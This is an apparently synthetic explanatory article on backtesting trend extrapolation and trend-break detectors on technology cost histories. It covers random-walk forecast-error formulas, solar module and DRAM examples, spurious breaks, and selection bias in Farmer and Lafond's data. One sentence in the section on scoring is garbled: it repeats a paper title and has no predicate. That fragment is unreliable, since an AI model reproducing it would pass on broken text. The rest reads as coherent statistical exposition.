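# Testing trend extrapolation and trend-break detection on the history of technology

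## What it means to backtest a trend or a trend break

Many technologies get cheaper or better at a fairly steady percentage rate for years, and forecasters often predict a technology's future by extending that rate. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) do the same with test scores and computing power, and they also watch for progress to speed up. Researchers can check both practices against history with a backtest, or hindcast. They pick a past date, hide all later data, apply the method to the rest, and compare the result with what happened.

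The price of memory chips had historically fallen by about 40% a year, but between 1995 and 1999 it fell by about 60% a year. An analyst in 2000 who extended the old rate for five years would have forecast a final price of 7.8% of the starting level. Extending the new rate would have given 1.0%, less than a seventh as much. Both rates of decline come from the economist Kenneth Flamm, who told a symposium in 2001 that the faster pace did not look sustainable, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, also thought the acceleration could be temporary, because it followed from the chip industry's switch from a three-year to a two-year product cycle. Both economists reasoned from causes, whereas backtests measure how often similar accelerations lasted in other technologies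 and how wrong forecasters would have been if they had extended the old trend.

### Trends, breaks and their look-alikes

On an ordinary chart, a cost that falls 20% a year traces a curve that flattens as it nears zero. On a logarithmic scale it traces a straight line, because equal distances stand for equal ratios and the step from 100 to 80 is as tall as the step from 10 to 8. If the cost in year $t$ is $p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$, its logarithm is $y_t = y_0 + \mu t$. A trend is a steady rate of change, here the slope $\mu$. The generalised Moore's law, named after the observation about transistor counts on chips, is the hypothesis that technologies in general improve exponentially with time. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate $\mu$ at −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year.

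A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's growth rate. A level shift is a one-off jump or drop after which growth continues at the old rate, and an outlier is a single odd reading after which the series returns to its old line. Suppose a cost starts at 100, falls 20% a year to reach 51.2 in year 3, and then falls 40% in year 4.

| Year | Old trend continues | Outlier | Level shift | Trend break |
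|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 24.6 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 19.7 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 6.6 |

In year 4 nobody can tell the last three columns apart. In year 5 they can be distinguished, but only because the example has no noise. The level shift and the trend break differ by 0.29 in natural logarithms that year. Farmer and Lafond estimate the standard deviation of the yearly shocks at 0.15 for solar modules and 0.38 for DRAM, the standard memory chip. For a series as noisy as DRAM, one more year of data would not be enough to tell a level shift from a trend break.

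What counts as a normal deviation also depends on the statistical model. Fitting a straight line through the logarithms treats each year's deviation as a small outlier that is gone the following year. In a random walk with drift, the series moves each year by a constant average step plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate, so every year has a small level shift. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because it forecasts technology costs more accurately on average, especially a few years ahead.

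### Two tasks and how to score them

Extrapolation means extending a trend from a past date. Researchers score it by the forecast error, usually the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted values, and report the error separately for each horizon, or number of years ahead. In the table, suppose a forecaster extends the old trend from year 3. If the change was a level shift, the error stays constant, and the actual cost is 25% below the forecast in year 4 and still 25% below it in year 7. If the change was a trend break, the error compounds, and by year 7 the forecast is 3.2 times the actual cost.

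An error means little without something to compare it with. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016), or *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016)

One paper compares its hindcasts of economic growth with a reference forecast in which the growth rates of the 1950s continue. Its skill score is one minus the ratio of the hindcast's error to the reference forecast's error. A perfect hindcast scores 1, one as accurate as the reference scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

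A breakpoint detector is a statistical procedure for deciding whether and when a series changed its behaviour. Its hit rate is the share of real breaks that it finds within a stated time. Its false-alarm rate is how often it reports a break when none occurred, per test or per year. Neither figure is informative alone, since a detector that raises an alarm at every new data point has a perfect hit rate. Detection delay is the time between the real break and the alarm. Chip prices began falling faster in the mid-1990s, and the first version of *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006), which studies that change, dates from July 2003. Dating a break years later is much easier than detecting it as it happens, so a researcher backtesting a detector has to feed it the series one period at a time and record when the first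 alarm comes.

The remaining measure is persistence. A detected break persisted if the later rate of change stayed closer to the new rate than to the old one. For the analyst of 2000, who was comparing annual falls of 40% and 60%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is a fall of about 51% a year.

Measuring a detector's hit rate requires knowing where the true breaks are. Researchers know this for simulated series, where they insert the breaks themselves, but for a historical cost series they can only judge whether an apparent break lasted. Few studies have tested detectors directly on technology series, so the evidence has to come from simulations, forecasting studies in economics, extrapolation backtests on technology costs, and histories of individual breaks. The extrapolation backtests offer some indirect evidence. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their data and did not model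 them, so their forecast errors include any effect of those breaks. They conclude that breaks were not large and common enough to prevent forecasting, but this does not show whether a detector could have caught them in time.

### Training windows and the trouble with a good fit

Every backtest needs a rule for which past data the method may use. With a fixed window, the researcher fits the trend once, on one period. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* uses 1950 to 1960 as its training period and compares the resulting forecasts with growth between 2000 and 2010. The result depends heavily on the decade chosen. A rolling window keeps the same length and moves forward with the forecast date. Farmer and Lafond use the five most recent yearly changes, forecast every later year in the series, move forward a year and repeat. With an expanding window, the method uses all the data up to the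 forecast date. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested rival laws of progress this way on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*.

The choice of window matters most after a break. Suppose an analyst in year 7 of the trend-break column averages the yearly logarithmic changes. A fixed window over years 0 to 3 gives a decline of 20% a year, an expanding window gives 32%, and a rolling window of three changes gives the true new rate of 40%. But the short rolling window is also more likely to show a false acceleration. In year 5 of the level-shift column, it gives a decline of 27% a year, although the underlying rate has not changed.

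Farmer and Lafond compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes and found that forecast errors shrank as the window grew, roughly as they would if the underlying rates were constant. If large breaks had been frequent, including older data should have made the forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of their technologies had enough data for windows longer than 16 changes, so the finding provides little evidence about longer histories.

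Rolling windows produce many forecasts from little data. Farmer and Lafond obtained 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years, but these overlap heavily and are far from independent tests. Long series also dominate the count. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the 79-year series for American milk production supplies about a fifth of the total, while a 15-year series supplies 45 forecasts. They checked that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. To deal with the overlap, they simulated copies of the whole dataset and ran the same forecasting procedure on each, which showed how much the errors would vary by chance.

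Backtesting is necessary because a close fit to known data is poor evidence of forecasting ability. Nagy and colleagues tested a model by the economist William Nordhaus that combines the generalised Moore's law with Wright's law, the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The model fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on data not used to fit it. Cumulative production tends to grow exponentially, so its effect is hard to separate from that of time, and a model that includes both can attribute the fall in cost to them in almost any proportion. Similarly, an analyst who can add a trend break wherever it most improves the fit will always get a closer fit, whether or not the trend changed.

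### How hindsight gets in

A backtest that hides the later years can still contain knowledge of them, because statistical offices and researchers revise old figures. The version of a dataset that existed at a given date is its data vintage. Jorgenson describes a case where the vintage matters. Before 1997 the official US producer price index did not hold the quality of chips constant, so it missed the acceleration of 1994, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not revise the old figures. Other economists built quality-adjusted indexes that clearly show the acceleration. A backtest on one of these indexes would credit a detector with finding a break that was absent from the official producer prices of the time. Measurement methods can also suggest a slowdown. The World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015) summarises research by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and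 Daniel Sichel on why the producer price index showed microprocessor prices barely falling after the mid-2000s. They concluded that the index's method was unsuitable for these chips.

Selection is harder to undo. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) defines survivorship bias as the error of considering only the successful members of a group. Technologies attract data collectors when they succeed, and Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies mainly by data availability. They then dropped 13 of 66 because the full series showed no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through those series could not have known to leave them out, so the results describe technologies that turned out to improve. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, studies how technologies spread and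 keeps only series that cover a complete S-curve, the path from slow to rapid growth and then to levelling off, which excludes technologies that stalled early. Wagenvoort also removed outliers by hand, and tested whether the results depended on such judgements. The problem is probably worse for trend breaks, since some series are famous because they broke, and a collection of famous breaks will make lasting breaks look common.

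Researchers can also tune a method using the outcomes it is meant to predict. Farmer and Lafond needed a value for how strongly one year's shock carries over into the next. The average of their estimates for individual technologies was 0.25, but they got a much better match with 0.63, which they had chosen to reproduce the observed forecast errors. They acknowledge this, and argue that a single parameter estimated from more than 6,000 forecasts should be reasonably reliable. That argument is somewhat weaker because the forecasts overlap. Using 0.63 doesn't change the central forecasts, but it widens the error bands, so the bands fit well partly because the value was chosen to make them fit. Trend-break detectors have more settings to tune, including the alarm threshold, the minimum time between breaks and the starting year, and someone who already knows when the break happened can easily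 find settings that detect it.

### The available series

Most technology backtests draw on the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators created at the Santa Fe Institute from research articles, government reports and market research. Each series gives a product's inflation-adjusted unit cost for each year, or its price where costs are unavailable. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years, and their longest series ran to 39. Farmer and Lafond used a related set, republished in Our World in Data's *Costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2026), in which many series have only 15 or 20 points. Of its 53 improving technologies, 39 are chemicals and four are computer hardware. Much of the chemical data stops around 1970 because it comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

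The units are also imperfect, because a product such as a television set changes over the decades in a way that a kilowatt-hour does not. Such flaws add noise, and Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner data would make the forecasts look better, but they cannot say that a more representative sample would do the same. The 51 series in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) come from cost curves that earlier researchers had published, which are not a representative sample of technologies. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), uses a newer collection of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, but it tracks their spread rather than their cost.

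Short series limit detection more than extrapolation. Fifteen annual points contain 14 yearly changes, so a detector that needs five changes on each side of a break can consider only five possible dates, and few years remain afterwards to show whether the new rate lasted. Researchers who study forecast errors get around the shortage by pooling data across technologies, assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of random process with different rates and amounts of noise. Analysts can use the pooled data to estimate how large errors usually are, but not to determine whether one particular series has just broken.

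Most series on AI capabilities are shorter still, and they often include only new best scores, which come whenever developers release stronger models. Such a series can never fall, so disappointing models don't appear in it. It stays flat between new best scores and then jumps, and each jump presents the same puzzle as year 4 in the table.

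## How far an unbroken trend can stray by chance

A technology can end up well ahead of its forecast, or well behind it, without any change in its underlying rate of progress. Assuming that costs follow a random walk with drift, Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the size of an ordinary forecast error. An analyst can rearrange it to find how much faster progress has to become, and for how long, before chance is no longer a good explanation.

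### Shocks that fade and shocks that stay

The traditional way to fit a trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of the yearly costs:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is noise, independent from year to year. Deviations from the line don't carry over to later years, so a forecaster who knew the line exactly would make errors of the same typical size 20 years ahead as one year ahead.

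In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i$$

The two equations differ only in the last term, which is now the sum of all the shocks so far. If the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation $K$, their variances add, and after $\tau$ years the total has a standard deviation of $K\sqrt{\tau}$. With a $K$ of 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.15 after one year and 0.67 after 20.

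### Deriving the forecast error

Suppose a forecaster in year $t$ estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes. The estimate is their average, and because the intermediate values cancel, it depends only on the two ends of the window:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead starts from the latest observation and adds the estimated drift, giving $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$. The actual value will be $y_t + \mu\tau$ plus the shocks that arrive in the meantime. Subtracting the forecast from the actual value leaves the error:

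$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The first term comes from misjudging the drift. An average of $m$ independent changes has variance $K^2/m$, and multiplying by $\tau$ turns this into $K^2\tau^2/m$. The second term is the sum of $\tau$ new shocks, with variance $K^2\tau$. One term depends only on past shocks and the other only on future ones, so the variances add:

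$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Farmer and Lafond credit this result to a 1991 paper by Sampson. The $\tau$ term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in estimating the drift. It shrinks as the history gets longer but grows faster with the horizon than the $\tau$ term does, and the two are equal when the horizon is as long as the history. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, error in the estimated drift accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

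The estimate of the drift depends only on the ends of the window, so a forecaster can improve it by waiting for a longer record but not by measuring more often. Monthly data over five years give 60 changes instead of five, but each monthly shock is a random step of the same walk, so the uncertainty about the annual rate is the same. Monthly data would, however, give a better estimate of $K$.

### Estimated noise and correlated shocks

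In practice forecasters don't know $K$ either, so they estimate it from the same $m$ changes. Farmer and Lafond divide each forecast error by the estimate $\hat K$ to get the normalised error, which can be compared between stable and volatile technologies. Dividing again by $\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}$ makes errors at different horizons comparable. If the true $K$ were used, this rescaled error would follow a normal distribution. But five changes can be similar by chance, and dividing by a $\hat K$ that is much too small makes an ordinary error look very large. The rescaled error therefore follows Student's t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution.

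For $m = 5$, 95% of rescaled errors should lie within ±2.78, compared with ±1.96 under the normal distribution. For $m = 33$ the limits are ±2.04, so the correction hardly matters. The mean squared error grows by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for 33. The t distribution is the same for every technology and horizon, so Farmer and Lafond could pool the errors of 53 technologies and test the formula against them.

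The derivation assumed independent shocks, whereas in the actual data a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond represent this with an integrated moving average model, or IMA(1,1):

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Each new shock $v_t$ moves the cost in its own year, and a fraction $\theta$ of it moves the cost again the year after. If the new shocks have variance $\sigma^2$, the yearly changes have variance $K^2 = (1+\theta^2)\sigma^2$, and neighbouring changes have a correlation of $\theta/(1+\theta^2)$. The full formula for the variance of the error is

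$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = \frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[(1+\theta)^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) - 2\theta\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{m} + \frac{\tau^2}{m^2}\right)\right]$$

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* gives a simpler version for long windows and horizons, which multiplies the uncorrelated variance by $(1+\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2)$. Almost every shock eventually moves the cost by $1+\theta$ times its size, so it adds $(1+\theta)^2\sigma^2$ to the variance of the total. If yearly changes were uncorrelated, each would add only $(1+\theta^2)\sigma^2$. With Farmer and Lafond's preferred $\theta$ of 0.63, neighbouring changes have a correlation of 0.45, the variance is 1.9 times as large, and typical errors are 38% larger.

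Some of this correlation probably arises because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year. Farmer and Lafond point out that averaging creates autocorrelation by itself. If a price follows a random walk from day to day, successive changes in its yearly average have a correlation of about 0.25, equivalent to a $\theta$ of 0.27. This $\theta$ is close to 0.25, the average of their estimates for individual technologies, but well below their preferred value of 0.63.

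### Solar modules 5 and 20 years ahead

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes up to 2013. The standard error of the drift is $0.15/\sqrt{33}$, or 0.026. So even with 33 years of data, the true rate of decline could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14% a year.

The central forecast five years ahead is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61% of the starting price. Without autocorrelation, the standard deviation of the error in the log price is $0.15\sqrt{5 + 25/33} = 0.36$. Farmer and Lafond use two standard deviations as a 95% band. Here that is 0.72 in logarithms, so the band runs from the forecast price divided by 2.1 to the forecast price multiplied by 2.1. At 20 years the standard deviation is 0.85 and the factor is 5.5. Correlated shocks widen both bands.

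| Years ahead | Central forecast, % of starting price | 95% band, independent shocks | 95% band, $\theta = 0.63$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 30% to 125% (factor of 2.1) | 24% to 156% (factor of 2.6) |
| 20 | 14% | 2.5% to 74% (factor of 5.5) | 1.3% to 136% (factor of 10) |

Even if the trend of falling prices is unbroken, modules can be more expensive after five years than at the start, and with correlated shocks this is possible even after 20 years. Farmer and Lafond estimate a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With independent shocks the same calculation gives 1.3%, so the choice of $\theta$ considerably affects the estimated probability of unlikely outcomes.

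These bands also depend on having a long history. With the same $\hat K$ but only five past changes, the 20-year band would extend a factor of 20 either way, or a factor of 64 after allowing for the t distribution, which would make the forecast close to useless.

Solar module prices have since fallen faster than the central forecast. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* puts the drop in the global average module price since 2017 at 75%. A drift of −0.10 would have produced a 55% fall in eight years. The gap is only 1.2 standard deviations with independent shocks and 0.9 with correlated ones, which is too small to show that the trend broke.

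### How large a change in slope has to be

Anyone who suspects a trend break will compare the growth rate before it with the growth rate after it. Under the random walk, the average of $m_1$ changes before the suspected break has variance $K^2/m_1$, and the average of $m_2$ changes after it has variance $K^2/m_2$. The two periods share no shocks, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = K\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_1} + \frac{1}{m_2}}$$

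Dividing the standard deviation of a $\tau$-year forecast error by $\tau$ gives the same expression, with $\tau$ in place of $m_2$. Testing whether the growth rate has changed since a given date is therefore the same as testing whether a forecast made on that date has missed by more than chance would explain.

Suppose that after 33 years at −0.10, solar prices fall twice as fast for five years, at −0.20. Modules would end up 39% cheaper than the old trend predicted, and many observers would call that a new era. But the standard error of the difference between the two rates is $0.15\sqrt{1/33 + 1/5} = 0.072$, so the difference of 0.10 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. The doubled rate would have to last 13 years for the difference to reach two standard errors, or nine years if the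 old rate were known exactly.

Autocorrelation makes the evidence even weaker, because five fast years in a row carry less information when each one makes the next more likely. With a $\theta$ of 0.25 the difference is 1.2 standard errors, and with 0.63 it is 1.1. With 0.63, the doubled rate would have to last about 34 years for the difference to reach two standard errors. This may be too pessimistic for solar modules, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimated an autocorrelation parameter of about −0.02 for their deviations from Wright's law. But estimates from single short series are unreliable, which is why both papers apply one value to all technologies.

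Solar is also a noisy case. Farmer and Lafond found that $K$ rises with the speed of improvement across their improving technologies, roughly as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate. A typical technology that improves at 0.10 a year would have a $K$ of about 0.10, and the same doubling over five years would be 2.2 standard errors from no change if its shocks were independent. For memory chips, the yearly rate rose by 0.41 in logarithms in the late 1990s. With the DRAM $K$ of 0.38, even an analyst who knew the old rate exactly would have had a standard error of 0.19 after four years. The acceleration was therefore about 2.1 standard errors from no change, or 1.6 with a $\theta$ of 0.63.

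All of these ratios overstate the evidence for a break, because they are calculated as if the analyst had chosen the date of the break before looking at the data. In practice, people notice a fast stretch and then test it. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe the standard remedy, which is to calculate the test statistic at every admissible date and compare the largest with a threshold derived for the largest of many statistics. That threshold is higher than the usual two standard errors, so a ratio of 1.4 falls even further short of it.

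### Why the wrong noise model finds breaks everywhere

Many break tests assume that the data follow a straight line with independent noise. When the data follow a random walk instead, these tests often detect false breaks, because accumulated shocks keep the series above the fitted line for years and then below it for years. Independent noise would almost never produce runs that long, so they register as a change in the trend.

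When separate lines are fitted to the two halves of an unbroken random walk, their slopes differ by chance. For a walk of 34 yearly prices, as many as in Farmer and Lafond's solar series, with a $K$ of 0.15, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.057. A test that treats the deviations from the lines as independent will typically calculate a standard error of only 0.012, because the fitted lines follow the wandering of the series and leave little scatter around them. With the usual threshold of two standard errors, the test would report a break in about two-thirds of these unbroken series.

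Longer series make this worse, because the calculated standard error shrinks faster than the real one. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that a straight line accounts for about 44% of the variance of random walks with no drift, however long they are. Conventional tests usually classify these trends as real, and a common correction for autocorrelation only partly solves the problem.

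A test that searches for the best break date also tends to pick one near the middle of the series when shocks accumulate and there is no break. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995) showed this in *Spurious Break*, and Bai (1998) proved it mathematically in *A Note on Spurious Break*. The biggest swings in a random walk unfold over much of its length. A split near the middle can separate the high part of a swing from the low part, while a split near either end leaves most of the swing on one side. A break near the middle also looks the most convincing on a chart, because there is a long stretch of data at each rate.

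Casini and Perron explain that a test for a break should use the yearly changes, as the standard error in the previous section does, if the series is a random walk, and the levels if shocks fade. The choice can decide the result. If solar prices scattered independently around a line, with the same spread in their yearly changes, five years at the doubled rate would put the final price alone more than four standard deviations below the old line. That would be very strong evidence of a break, but the same prices are only weak evidence if they follow a random walk.

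Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that most technology series are too short for the tests that distinguish the two models, so they rely on the random walk's better forecasts instead. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* adds some evidence from Wright's law, because a regression on the levels showed a standard warning sign of a spurious relationship in about half of its series. Casini and Perron also review tests designed to work under either model, and rate one by Perron and Yabu as the most powerful overall. These tests are useful when an analyst doesn't know which model is right, but they can't make up for having only five years of data.

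Real series may also combine both kinds of noise. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, looked for boundaries between rock layers in about 4,000 measurements from a borehole. A standard detector, which assumed a constant average between breaks and independent noise, marked far too many boundaries. Requiring stronger evidence for each break reduced the number, but it was still too high. Their method lets the average drift as a random walk between breaks and allows for autocorrelated noise, and it gave a much more plausible set of layers. It counts a jump as a break only if it is large compared with the ordinary steps of the drift, so it will miss real breaks that are small.

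Climate researchers have had the same argument about a change in slope. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of the central England temperature record, points out that autocorrelation and sudden shifts can produce similar runs of high or low readings. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, discuss the apparent surge in global warming around 2015, when the fitted rate rose from 0.015 to 0.021 °C a year. They cite an analysis by Beaulieu and colleagues, who found that about half of each year's deviation carried over into the next. Once the analysis allowed for this carry-over, the surge was no longer statistically significant. It would have had to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

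That result showed only that the data were too noisy to tell whether warming had accelerated. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, removed the estimated influence of known natural variability from the temperature record, and the acceleration became statistically significant. An analyst could similarly try to subtract the effects of temporary influences, such as raw material prices, from technology costs. If that halved the $K$ for solar modules, five years at the doubled rate would be 2.8 standard errors from no change instead of 1.4.

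## How large forecast errors were across many technologies

If a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year, a forecaster who extends the last five years' trend for a decade will typically miss by a factor of two. That estimate comes from hindcasts of several dozen technologies. Nagy and colleagues compared rival laws of progress. Farmer and Lafond compared the errors of simple trend extrapolation with the errors that chance would produce, and François Lafond and others applied the same method to Wright's law in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

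### Six laws on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six laws. The first two were the generalised Moore's law and Wright's law. The third, Goddard's law, attributes falling costs to economies of scale, so it makes unit cost depend on annual rather than cumulative production. The fourth, by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, combines Goddard's law with Wright's. The last two were Wright's law with a one-year lag and the Nordhaus model, which the researchers dropped because it forecast so badly.

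Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts by a narrow margin. Moore's law did slightly worse at long horizons, and the difference was on the boundary of statistical significance at the 5% level. Goddard's law was the least accurate at short horizons. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was the least accurate at long ones, probably because its extra parameter let it fit noise. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

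The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 with each year of the forecast horizon, so the error grew faster at longer horizons. Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to data up to 2009 and predicted that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected a typical error of a factor of 2 in either direction for 2020, and of about 5 for 2030.

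Errors were large even in the first year because the forecasts started from the fitted trend line rather than the latest cost. Solar costs had recently risen above the line, so the solar forecast began with a sudden drop to it. Nagy and colleagues chose this method because earlier researchers had presented the laws that way and because it made the errors more stable.

### Errors up to 20 years ahead, and beyond

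Farmer and Lafond started each forecast from the latest cost. With no limit on the horizon, they could make 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies, the longest 73 years ahead. Their main results use the 6,391 forecasts of 20 years or less, and adding the longer ones made little difference. The longer forecasts are weak evidence anyway, because about four-fifths of them are for American milk production, including every forecast more than 34 years ahead. Evidence is thin even within the 20-year limit, since only 26 of the 53 series are long enough for a ten-year forecast and only nine for a 20-year forecast.

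The errors grew with the horizon much as the random-walk formula predicts, but with independent shocks the formula gave mean squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Setting $\theta$, the share of each shock that carries over into the next year, to 0.25 still gave errors that were somewhat too small over the first six years. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well overall, so the table uses the formula with that value to summarize their size. It shows the results for a technology that improves by 0.10 a year in logarithms and has yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is typical for technologies improving at that rate. A typical error in the table is one standard deviation.

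| Years ahead | Central forecast, % of starting cost | Typical error, 5 past changes | Typical error, 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | 61% | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | 37% | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | 14% | factor of 3.7 | factor of 2.5 |

A forecast based on five past changes in cost will usually be right that the technology gets cheaper, but often badly wrong about how much. After ten years, the cost should be lower than at the start about 92% of the time, and about two-thirds of outcomes should fall between 18% and 75% of the starting cost.

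Farmer and Lafond also used their simulated datasets to test whether errors from all technologies and horizons, once rescaled, followed a single Student's t distribution. With $\theta = 0.63$, the real errors differed from that distribution no more than chance would explain. With $\theta = 0.25$, the fit was poor enough to reject (p-values between 0.1% and 1%), and with independent shocks it was much worse. Because of how they chose 0.63, the test is more informative about the distribution's shape than its width.

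The yearly shocks showed little sign of being heavy-tailed. In simulations, heavy-tailed shocks increased errors mainly at short horizons. The real errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than the model predicted, but chance could explain the difference. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that there was some evidence for it, based on fewer and fewer technologies.

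### How selection affects the errors

To check whether a few technologies were driving the results, Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time leaving out a random half of the technologies. The errors still grew with the forecast horizon in the same way. This check can't correct for technologies that never entered the database, or for the 13 they excluded because their costs had not clearly fallen.

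The exclusions probably made the forecasts look better, because a filter applied to the whole series tends to remove technologies that improve for a while and then stop. These are harder to forecast, since a forecaster would have extended the early improvement. Flat or rising costs are not hard to forecast in themselves, and refined cane sugar, one of the excluded products, was among the easiest in Nagy and colleagues' test. With all 66 technologies, the tendency for progress to be slower than forecast at long horizons would probably have been stronger.

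The filter also affects the link between speed and noise that the table relies on. A technology passed if its improvement was large compared with its yearly shocks, so slow, noisy technologies such as Brazilian ethanol tended to fail. Ethanol's cost fell by about 5% a year, but its shocks had a standard deviation of 0.22, almost four times what Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationship gives for that speed. The relationship may therefore underestimate the noise of slow technologies.

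Lafond and colleagues warn that the published curves they used also have a "strong sample bias". Early studies suggested that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, but Lafond and colleagues think this figure almost certainly reflects which products people chose to study.

Cost also captures only part of a technology's progress. Nagy and colleagues point out that a computer also has a speed, a storage capacity and a size, and that buyers may care more about cost in some periods than in others. Some series record prices instead of costs, and prices can fall faster or slower than costs when firms change their margins. The hindcasts therefore measure how well forecasters could have predicted the cost of a roughly constant unit. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of performance, and a sudden gain in what a product can do may not show up in its unit cost.

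The three hindcasts are also not fully independent, because they share much of their data and Farmer co-wrote all of them. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at a single Oxford institute. When these studies agree, it is partly because they share data and modelling choices.

### How many breaks the errors could hide

Farmer and Lafond remark that the errors already include the effects of breaks. This is reassuring for someone who only needs an error band, because the value of 0.63 widened the bands to allow for breaks. But the pooled errors do not show how common breaks were, because frequent breaks and stronger carry-over between years can produce almost the same errors.

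A calculation with the technology from the table shows how close the two can be. Suppose the true value of $\theta$ is 0.25, the average of the estimates for individual technologies. Suppose also that in one forecast in ten, the rate of improvement doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 just after the forecast date and stays there. After $\tau$ years, each of these breaks adds $0.10\tau$ to the error, so they add $0.1 \times (0.10\tau)^2$ to the mean squared error.

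| Years ahead | $\theta = 0.25$, no breaks | $\theta = 0.25$, one forecast in ten meets a break | $\theta = 0.63$, no breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 1.37 | 1.77 | 1.71 |

The last two columns are nearly identical. With only five past changes, most of the long-run error comes from misjudging the drift, and that error grows in proportion to the horizon, as does the error from a break. The result would be the same if improvement stopped in one case out of ten, because it depends on the size of the change, not its direction.

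Farmer and Lafond's good fit is compatible with no breaks and with quite a lot of them, so it is not evidence that a tenth of the forecasts did meet such a break. Longer windows would separate the two cases better. With 16 past changes, the version with breaks gives a mean squared error about a quarter larger at 20 years, but only five of the 53 series are long enough to check this.

For Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues estimated an average carry-over of 0.19 from individual technologies, but a value of about 0.4 was needed to match the forecast errors. The best-matching value also changed with the length of the window and the maximum horizon. They take this as a sign that the underlying process was not constant or that the model was wrong in some other way. Trend breaks would explain it, but so would differences between technologies that the model ignores.

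Slow accelerations can also be hard to detect from forecast errors. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long periods. But a forecaster who re-estimates the drift each year from the last five changes will follow a gradual acceleration quite closely, so the acceleration adds little to the errors at short horizons.

### Whether production data help

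If costs fall because manufacturers learn from experience, knowing how much they will produce should improve a forecast. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They used the same window of five yearly changes, but estimated how much cost changed for a given change in cumulative production.

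The comparison also assumed that future production was known, which gave Wright's law an advantage that no real forecaster has. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

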